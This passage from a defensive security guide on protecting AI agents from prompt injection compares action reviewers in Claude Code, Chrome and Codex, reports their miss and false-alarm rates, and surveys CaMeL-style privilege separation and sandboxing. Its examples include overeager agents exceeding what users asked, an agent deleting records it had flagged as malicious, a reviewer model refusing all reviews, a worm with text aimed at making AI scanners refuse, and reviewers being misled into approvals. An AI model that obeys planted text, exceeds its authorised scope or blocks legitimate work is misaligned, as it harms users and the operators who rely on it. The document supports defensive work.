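The clearest partial success is a version of the Shai-Hulud worm, malware that spreads through npm packages, containing text intended to make AI scanners refuse to analyse it. Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, described this version in June 2026. Cohen gave the file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Every Claude setup refused, as did Gemini when software called it directly. Gemini's chatbot, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the malware.

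The models that refused had not classified the file as safe. In some cases, Cohen saw the model begin to describe the malicious code before the safety filter erased its answer. The attack therefore works only if the scanning software treats a refusal as a pass. Cohen recommends sending files that trigger a refusal to another kind of analysis or to a person, and treating text aimed at the scanner as evidence that the file is malicious. JFrog didn't report any case of the worm getting past a company's scanner this way.

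### Strip, label, summarise or block

When a screen flags an item, the defender can remove the suspicious part, mark it as untrusted, replace it with a summary, or withhold the whole item.

Stripping lets the agent keep working, but it can delete legitimate content and destroy evidence. If Koi's scanner had first removed every comment addressed to AI tools, it would have lost the clue that exposed the package. The security team should therefore get the original, and the agent only the cleaned copy. Removing too much can also make the rest harder to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) found that smaller models obeyed instructions planted in real websites up to 8% of the time when they received plain text, and less often when the page's structure was intact. In Kachuee and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.6 Terra, a filter that kept only material relevant to the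 task did not help. Successful attacks went from 27.1% to 27.8%, and completed tasks fell from 50.0% to 47.2%.

Labelling preserves all the content but relies on the agent to act on the label. In the same tests, marking outside text as untrusted cut attacks that waste the agent's effort on decoy problems from 34.5% to 0.7%. Attacks that spread instructions from one agent to another fell only from 24.0% to 22.1%. Labels add little enough overhead to use everywhere, but the company shouldn't depend on them to protect a payment.

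Summaries lose detail and can hide where a claim came from. A false statement in a supplier's email is still the supplier's statement after a model has reworded it, so the summary needs the same provenance label as the email. A stricter approach is to extract only fixed fields, such as the invoice number, the amount and the due date, which leaves no room for persuasive text. This works better for invoices than for tasks that depend on reading the text itself. FIDES, a defence in Kachuee and colleagues' comparison, keeps outside text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. It stopped almost all attacks on two benchmarks, but accuracy on questions the agent had to answer from documents fell from 81% to 49%.

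Blocking protects best against a correctly identified attack, and its false alarms do the most harm. In Wang and colleagues' tests on web tasks, one classifier reduced the attack success rate from 31% to 13%, but the agent's score on harmless tasks dropped from 99% to 8%. Outsiders can also use blocking to stop an agent's work. Unit 42 lists pages designed to set off safety filters so that AI assistants will refuse to process them.

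The invoice agent can use a different response for each part of its work. Software extracts the payment fields from every invoice and compares them with the purchase order and the supplier register. The agent reads the rest of the email, with a label, only when it must answer a supplier's question. If the screen flags an attachment or returns no verdict, the attachment goes to someone in accounts with the invoice's due date, so that a false alarm doesn't cause a late payment.

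## Choosing what an automated action reviewer may read

A content screen will miss some hostile text, which the invoice agent will then read. The next check is the action reviewer, and whoever builds it has to decide how much of the agent's session it may read.

Suppose the agent proposes to pay €12,400 to an account number it found in an email. A reviewer that reads the email can see where the number came from, but the sender can try to persuade the reviewer as well as the agent. Withholding the email makes the reviewer harder for the sender to influence, but the reviewer then can't tell whether the number came from the supplier register, a fraudster or a mistake by the model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all deployed reviewers, and each made this choice differently.

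### Claude Code: requests and commands, without the results

In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewer replaces most approval prompts. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the reviewer read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own prose. Anthropic removed the prose because the agent might write a persuasive justification for a bad action, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved it.

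Anthropic argues that the reviewer rarely needs the material it isn't shown. If a web page causes the agent to send stored passwords to an outside address, the reviewer can see from the command alone that the agent is doing something the user never requested.

When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's prose and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent exceeds what the user asked for in order to finish the job. The company thinks the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

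The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the model rereads the same material, reasons about it and decides whether to keep the block. The second stage can only remove blocks, so it lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate.

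| Test set | Error measured | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the staff traffic, the second stage released about 810 of the 850 actions the first stage had blocked. In the leak test, it wrongly released about 39 actions, on top of the 18 the first stage had missed.

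The reviewer's limited inputs may partly explain why it missed more overeager actions than leaks. A leak is often visible in the command itself, which sends data to an outside address. To recognise an overeager action, the reviewer has to work out what the user agreed to, and it sometimes gets this wrong. The difference may also arise because the leaks were artificial while the overeager actions were real, and 52 cases give only a rough estimate. These figures come from a reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5.

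### What Anthropic added later

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, mostly facts that software collects or the operator supplies. It added some of this information after a two-week test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by showing the reviewer whether the code repository was public or private, the state of its files, and rules for handling sensitive data. The share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

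Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for such work itself and shows the reviewer the result. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reviewer also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Operators can add their own facts through a field that the reviewer treats as coming from the application. The reviewer doesn't see read-only lookups, such as file reads and searches.

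Each addition to what the reviewer reads gives someone else a way to influence it. A project can contain its own CLAUDE.md file, so the map of the agent's inputs should list everyone who can edit that file. Anthropic ignores reviewer settings stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own exceptions to the reviewer's rules.

The documented inputs apply to review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of requests to the main model. A company that depends on the reviewer not seeing tool results should ask Anthropic whether the server's reviews also exclude them.

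The user's own messages strongly influence the reviewer's decisions. *Ajar* (2026), a study of the permissions that agent defences leave open, tested auto mode with a range of tool calls. Auto mode allowed every call in the test when the instruction to make it was in the user's message. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but the Dispatch flaw let a browser extension send tasks in the user's name.

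Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it. The reviewer finds these limits by rereading the transcript for each action. In a long session, Claude Code may compress the transcript and drop the message that set the limit. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule when a limit must hold.

### Chrome: a description of the action

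Chrome's agent, which runs on Google's Gemini model, reads web pages and proposes the next click or entry. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that then checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The Critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the agent, which makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

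Parker accepts that the Critic has less context but argues that its job is also simpler. Neither Parker nor Berschadski's update for business customers, *Future Mode Part 2* (2026), lists what the metadata contains or gives an error rate. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much the Critic misses or how often it blocks legitimate work.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. A separate function, which also doesn't read web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. Google's full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also act. The first version tracked only the second list. These limits can stop a hijacked agent from taking data to an unrelated site, even if the Critic would have approved the action.

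Google adds human approval for payments, but its descriptions of this step differ. Berschadski writes that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a payment. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent may complete a purchase without permission and that its safeguards don't guarantee protection. A company should assume the agent may not pause and keep its own payment controls.

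### Codex: a transcript that includes tool outputs

By default, the sandbox for OpenAI's Codex blocks network access and typically limits the agent to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow requests to reach the network, edit a file outside that workspace or use an outside tool that requires approval.

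This reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript, which OpenAI says usually contains the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, and relevant tool calls and outputs. So Auto-review normally reads both kinds of material that Anthropic removes. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to find missing context, but rarely does.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports recall from OpenAI's tests. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer catches, or 100% minus the false-negative rate.

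| Synthetic test | Recall | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injections that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The injection result depends on which attacks count. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer let the missed cases through mainly because it judged them not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. The MonitoringBench test counts a whole run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, which is lenient because the rejection could come after the harm.

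The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that OpenAI staff had approved. The other 0.9% approximates a false-positive rate, although some of those blocks may have been correct, since people approve prompts so readily. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, only 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewer denied seven of those. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

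OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but OpenAI tested on synthetic cases and Anthropic on real ones, so the figures don't show which reviewer is more reliable.

After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to pursue the same result by another route. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. If the reviewer times out, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The action still doesn't run, because the product rules count a missing verdict as a block. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed these rules in its tests of Codex.

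A user can override a specific denial for one retry. Codex records the approval for that exact action and passes it to the reviewer with a special marker, so the reviewer doesn't have to find consent in the conversation. The reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn against treating it as a security guarantee.

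### One payment, three reviewers

Suppose the accounts manager types "Pay invoice 2291", without an account number. The agent reads the supplier's email and the supplier register, then proposes a payment of €12,400. The account number might have come from the register, or from a fraudster's message in the email thread. The table shows what each reviewer could establish in this case from the inputs its developer describes, although none of these products is an invoice system.

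| Question | Claude Code's reviewer | Chrome's Critic | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the manager want this invoice paid? | Yes, from the manager's message | Yes, if the metadata identifies the invoice | Yes, from the transcript |
| Where did the account number come from? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can tell if the transcript includes the source |
| Does the number match the register? | Can't tell unless the operator's software supplies the answer | Can't tell | Can tell if the transcript includes the register entry, or if it looks the entry up |
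| Can the email's sender influence the reviewer? | Only through the agent's tool calls | Only through the action's metadata | Yes, if the transcript includes the email |

Claude Code's reviewer would see a number but not where it came from. It might see that the agent had queried the register, but not what the register returned. Anthropic accepts this limitation in order to keep hostile text away from the reviewer. Its example is a job number that the user never mentioned, where the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a query or made it up.

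The reviewer should treat details the agent chose as unauthorised, so it may well block the payment. But it would have the same reason to block a payment to the correct account. If the manager then copies the account number from the email into a message approving the payment, the reviewer may allow it even though nobody has checked the register.

Chrome's Critic could veto a payment if the user had only asked the agent to compare prices, but here the manager did ask for a payment. The list of permitted sites doesn't help either, because the agent would use the same banking site for the right account and the wrong one. Protection depends on the confirmation step, and on the manager comparing the account number with the register.

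Auto-review could notice that the number in the email differs from the one in the register, unless someone has already configured the payment tool to run without approval. But the transcript is compact and may omit the relevant line. It may also include the fraudster's explanation for the new bank details, and Choi and colleagues showed how easily models mistake an outsider's text for trusted data.

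### When more context helps

Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested how much reviewers gain from extra context. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 software operations tasks. The tasks come from a benchmark that *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced to stress-test auto mode, and the requests are deliberately ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

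Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. These figures can't be used to rank the reviewers, because each judged only its own agent's proposals. The reviewers lacked essential information, since 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. A careful person with the same information would probably have approved many of these actions too.

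Yang and colleagues then had nine models judge the same actions with different inputs. They also added to each request a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change. The table gives the average share of out-of-scope actions that the models approved.

| What the reviewer read | Original request | Request with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs as well | 62% | 2% |
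| Tool outputs and the current details of each target, such as its owner | 59% | 1% |

Without a stated scope, the additional facts lowered false alarms from 25% to 16% but didn't reduce misses overall. Learning that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help the reviewer if no rule puts colleagues' files off limits. When there was such a rule, the reviewer needed the facts to apply it.

Seeing tool outputs made the clearest difference when the agent cancelled computing jobs by number, which resembles paying an account by number. When the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the reviewer approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them.

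These results fit Anthropic's experience that adding tool results didn't help, since its overeager cases also depended on what the user had agreed to. They also suggest that hiding tool results does more harm as an operator's rules become more precise. If a company's rule is "pay only accounts on the register", its reviewer must be able to check whether an account is on the register.

No attacker had planted text in the material the reviewers read, so the experiment measured the benefit of context but not its main danger. The scope sentences also came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always correct and complete, whereas real instructions will be incomplete.

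Even when the scope is stated clearly, a reviewer may approve actions that it recognises as poorly authorised. In one such run, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as having low authorisation. Of those, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In almost all of those approvals, it mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale. An operator who wants to require authorisation has to specify that low risk can't substitute for it.

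Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's reviewer, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but the model had refused all the second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope sentences included, none proposed an out-of-scope action. For a company with limited time, writing down what the agent may change looks like a better first step than redesigning the reviewer's inputs.

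A reviewer can also look up context only when it needs it. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes Auto-review for the coding tool Cursor, which is a separate product from OpenAI's Auto-review. Cursor's reviewer can open workspace files before deciding. This helps when a command runs a script, because the command looks the same whether the script is harmless or destructive.

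The reviewer can look up a file to get evidence without reading the whole transcript, but someone untrusted may have written that file. Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. They give no false-negative rate, so we don't know how often it allows dangerous actions.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Tests on selected actions can't show whether a reviewer reduces harm in everyday use, so Anthropic looked for evidence in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of seven out of ten meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

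At that severity or above, 6.3% of sessions under manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

But Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, so the percentages aren't rates of harm across all sessions. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, including ten seriously harmful ones. If the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions, including all the seriously harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the system flagged, so readers can't rule out this explanation for the difference.

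The users weren't randomly assigned either. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, and people who chose it may have had different habits or given the agent different work. Someone working on a live database might have kept manual approval because a mistake would be serious, and choices like that would make manual approval look worse than it is.

The result is still useful because it comes from real work, where people's own files were at risk. It is consistent with Anthropic's experiment on paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. It supports auto mode over manual approval as people use it in practice, but it can't show whether a reviewer with different inputs would have done better.

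### The agent still reads what the reviewer doesn't

Even when the email is hidden from the reviewer, the agent has to read it to do its job, and a false statement in it can change which account the agent proposes to pay. The reviewer then sees only the resulting payment request. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that takes over the agent might get past the reviewer too, and therefore also scans tool results before the agent reads them.

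The protection works best when the attacker needs the agent to do something that doesn't fit the request. If a supplier's email led the agent to upload the customer list, the reviewer could see that nobody had asked for an upload. But if the email only changes the account number, the agent still makes the payment the manager requested, and a reviewer that can't check the number has no reason to object.

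An outsider's words can also reach the reviewer inside the agent's own requests. For example, the invoice agent might copy a sentence from the email into the payment's description field. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the Critic "directly", which doesn't rule out this route. Fields with a fixed format, such as an amount or a date, leave less room for an outsider's words than free text does.

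Some harm occurs outside reviewed actions, because Claude Code and Codex both let routine actions run without review. An agent can also mislead its user when answering a question, as Bunq's assistant did, and a reviewer of tool calls might have nothing to examine.

### What to show the invoice agent's reviewer

The reviewer needs to be told where the account number came from and whether it matches the register. Ordinary software can supply both facts without showing the reviewer the email's text, and Claude Code's field for facts from the operator's software could carry them. For a payment, the reviewer could receive the following.

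| Input | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "Pay invoice 2291" | The accounts manager, through a signed-in channel |
| The exact action | €12,400 to a specific account | The payment system, from the agent's tool call |
| The permitted scope | Only undisputed invoices with a purchase order, to registered accounts | The company's policy file |
| Source of the account number | Register, email or unknown | Software that tracks where each value came from |
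| Register match | Yes, no or unknown | Software that queries the register |

The software should choose the last two values from a fixed list. If it copied a note from the supplier's record instead, it could put an outsider's text back in the reviewer's inputs. When the software can't determine a value, it should supply "unknown", and the payment should wait.

The payment system should still enforce the register match as a fixed rule. The reviewer is more useful for questions the rule doesn't cover. For example, if the manager wrote "leave anything we're still arguing about" earlier in the day, the reviewer can compare that message with the list of disputed invoices and block the payment.

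Some actions require the reviewer to read more. Before the agent replies to a supplier, for example, the reviewer has to read the draft to see whether it reveals another customer's prices. The reviewer can do this with the draft, the recipient's address and the company's disclosure rules. It doesn't need the supplier's original email, where the sender may have argued that those prices are fine to share.

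## Limiting the damage when a check is fooled

Even a reviewer with well-chosen inputs will sometimes approve a bad payment. An agent can also recognise a danger and go ahead anyway. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of agents on 300 attacks in fields such as education, finance and healthcare. In one run, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious, then deleted them.

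This is one example from a study of older models, such as GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how often current agents do the same. But it shows that noticing a risk isn't enough if nothing prevents the action. If the database had blocked bulk deletions from the agent's account, the records would have survived whatever the agent thought of the request.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown with the agents' access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now grants such access routinely. A limit on damage has to hold even when the agent, the reviewer and the approver have all been fooled, so ordinary software has to enforce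 it.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that plans

Privilege separation keeps dangerous powers away from the part of a system that handles untrusted content. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed a version for agents that uses two models. A planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content, which goes to a reader that has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that the planner refers to the reader's results by name. For example, it can tell the program to display "email summary 1" without seeing the summary. An instruction planted in the email therefore reaches only the reader, which has no tools to carry it out.

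Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a similar split on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They used 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single undefended agent. When one agent read the content and another acted, two attacks succeeded. When a single agent did both but the content was forced into a fixed format, about 92 succeeded. With both measures, none did. Cheng and Tsao had selected the attacks for their success against the undefended agent, so this result doesn't show how well the design would work against an attacker who knew about it.

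Separating the planner from the reader leaves a gap, because the plan still uses values that the reader supplies. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, the reader might take Bob's address from some meeting notes. If someone has tampered with the address in those notes, the planner sends the document to a stranger while following its plan exactly. For the invoice agent, the dangerous value is the account number. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the same gap when the reader drafts a reply, since private material can end up in the text that the plan sends.

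### How CaMeL tracks where values come from

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich designed a system called CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language, without seeing any untrusted content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter asks the reader and stores the answer.
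3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule that examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the accounts manager writes "Pay invoice 2291". The planner's program fetches the supplier's email, has the reader extract the amount, looks up the supplier's account in the register and requests the payment. The interpreter labels the amount "supplier's email" and the account number "register". A rule allows payments only to account numbers labelled "register". If the planner's program mistakenly took the account number from the email, the interpreter would refuse the payment. The email's author can't change the label, because the reader returns only a value.

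When a rule doesn't allow an action outright, the system can ask the user, which brings back approval fatigue. The design can also improve privacy by keeping the emails from the planner's supplier. Extracting an amount is easier than writing a program, so a smaller model on the company's own computers could read them instead.

Schmidt Sciences, a funder of CaMeL, reports in *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that in 2025 the system resisted nearly all known attacks and could still do most of its intended tasks. In the developers' tests on AgentDojo, two attacks counted as successful. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following a document's instructions, a case the developers considered outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

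### What strict rules cost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with CaMeL's rules off and on. They compared it with RANDORI, their successor to CaMeL. The attack counts below cover only the runs that finished.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | 5 of 622 | 67–71% |
| CaMeL, rules on | 0 of 588 | 37.5% |
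| RANDORI, rules on | 2 of 1,296 | 65–75% |

With the rules off, CaMeL still stopped more than 99% of the attacks. The rules therefore added little protection on this benchmark, and they cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. But the benchmark understates their value, because about two-thirds of its combinations of task and attack require an action that the planner would never include. Planning before reading stops those attacks without any rules. A company worried about altered account numbers mostly faces the other kind of attack, in which the plan already contains the action the attacker needs.

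The completion rates are rough because the banking suite has only 16 distinct tasks. But CaMeL also prevented much legitimate work in another test, as strict tracking did for Choi and colleagues. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on the full AgentDojo benchmark but completed only 29 of its 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the agent choose its next step after seeing each result, completed 59 of those tasks and stopped nearly as many attacks.

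RANDORI recovers much of the lost work in two ways. It first tests its program in an artificial bank, where it can correct mistakes without exposing the planner to real data. The planner may also mark particular untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. It must do this while writing the program, before outside text can influence it.

Endorsement also explains both of RANDORI's failures. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents before the program endorsed it. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked this attack, but completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Tracking provenance can't solve this problem, because the user had told the agent to pay whomever the file named. A company can avoid it by not giving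 the invoice agent such instructions.

Part of the burden comes from planners that don't know the rules and write programs that break them needlessly. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a planner that reads the rules for each tool and plans around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving an action. For example, the manager might confirm once that an amount is right, and the agent could then use it in several steps. For private information, the paper recommends approval of each action, because whether to share something depends heavily on the situation.

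Another weakness of CaMeL is that it checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring a security team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only at the end of a long investigation. Their system, CaMeLoT, examines every path through the program before any tool runs. If a path reaches the disconnection without an approval step, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planner, which can repair the program. The invoice agent could use the same method to ensure that every payment follows an approval lookup. The payment system would still have to check that the approval is genuine.

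One of CaMeLoT's sample rules forbids a payment if outside data influenced either the recipient or the amount. This rule would block every payment by the invoice agent whose amount came from the supplier's bill. The company would have to rewrite the plan to take the amount from the purchase order or the stored approval, and use the bill only for comparison.

Companies don't have to build such tracking themselves. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES, which labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. Microsoft has also described prototypes based on its GitHub coding assistant. A company should test that labels survive every step, whichever product it chooses. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could lose a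 label when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, and Choi and colleagues traced successful attacks to a similar bug.

### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a team of them. Suppose the invoice agent copies a supplier's words into its instructions to a subagent. The invoice agent's system labelled those words as untrusted, but the subagent's planner receives them as part of its user's request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated such an attack in which every agent ran CaMeL.

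The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and outside data. The interpreter ensures that the instruction contains nothing derived from a tool's output. The data keeps its labels, and the receiving planner can use it by name without reading it. The invoice agent would send the fixed instruction "Record the invoice in the attached data" and put the supplier's details in the data channel.

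Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5, so the test can't show how much either design adds for a model like GPT-5.5. The test also used no rules about data, so the result for multi-CaMeL covers only injected actions, not false values inside legitimate ones.

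These defenses reduce task completion less with better models. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Adding the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

### When the plan depends on what the agent sees

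A planner that can't see the data has to anticipate what the data might contain. That is feasible for paying an invoice, but much harder for an agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write a program in advance for every situation it might meet, such as a pop-up covering the page. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

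Rules are also harder to write for clicks. A rule can compare a payment's account number with a register, but a click at a given point on the screen might open a menu or send money. The program also chooses its branches based on what the reader reports, so false information on the screen can lead it into a branch that the plan permits but the user wouldn't want.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a defence that restricts what the agent may do in each branch. It blocked every attack in its developers' own benchmark. When they switched off the protection relevant to each attack, 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded, so advance planning alone gave little protection against them. A company can avoid much of the difficulty by connecting its agent directly to the payment system rather than having it click through the bank's website. The software then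 receives the payee and amount as separate values that a rule can check.

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the manager asks the agent to "do whatever the supplier needs", the supplier's email determines what the agent does. The agent can propose a list of actions for the manager to approve, or work with permissions so narrow that a bad choice does little harm.

### Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

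A company can limit damage without redesigning its agent. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company restricts the coding agents its staff use. Administrators require Codex to run in a sandbox that either forbids changes or confines them to the workspace, and users can't override this. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Separate rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and block specific dangerous commands or hold them for approval.

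Requiring approval for unfamiliar destinations makes sense for programmers, who often need a new website. An invoice agent deals with the same few systems every day, so its company can block everything else. Then no one has to judge a plausible request to contact a new address.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine what a deceived agent can do inside the systems it is allowed to reach. OpenAI keeps Codex's credentials in the operating system's protected store and ties logins to its own workspace. This makes the credentials harder to steal but doesn't stop the agent from misusing the access they give. Chrome's agent can ask the browser to sign in to a site, but the model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

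How long a credential lasts also matters. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a Microsoft agent that looks after cloud services. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous. Standing credentials, which remain valid between tasks, preserved its autonomy but increased the risk. Microsoft responded by moving control out of the model and into the software that runs it.

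For the invoice agent, the payments service could issue a credential only after it finds a stored approval. The credential would work for one payment of €12,400 to one registered account and expire after five minutes. The expiry limits what a thief could do later. The narrow scope matters more while the agent is working, because five minutes is long enough to make a false payment with a credential that covers any account.

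The agent should also have its own identity. Berschadski explains that in Chrome's business version, an agent can't access or export data unless the employee it works for is authorised to do so. That is a sensible upper limit, but the accounts manager is authorised to approve payments, so an agent with all the manager's powers could approve its own payment requests. The company should give the agent an account that can only request payments.

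### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Chrome applies a similar idea through Agent Origin Sets, which list the sites, or origins, that an agent may read or act on during a task. In the full design Parker describes, the browser withholds content from any site not on the lists, including ads and other material embedded in a permitted page. The agent may send data it has read only to sites where it is allowed to act. If a task requires a new site, a model related to the User Alignment Critic first decides whether the site is relevant.

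A web address can carry private information to whoever receives it, so fixed code lets the agent compose only known public addresses. Another fixed check makes the agent ask the user before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banks.

The browser enforces the lists even if the agent has been misled by a web page's content, but a model helps write them and could allow a site the task doesn't need. For a company whose agent always uses the same supplier portal and bank, a list written by an administrator would be simpler and more predictable.

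### Rules that no approval can override

A safety check should refuse some actions no matter who appears to have approved them. Claude Code's auto mode has hard denials for such actions. According to Anthropic, the reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own categories of hard denial.

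Hard denials work well against forged and stretched approvals, because approval no longer affects the outcome. But the reviewer is still a model and has to recognise that an action belongs to a forbidden category. If it mistakes an outside destination for an internal one, the denial doesn't apply.

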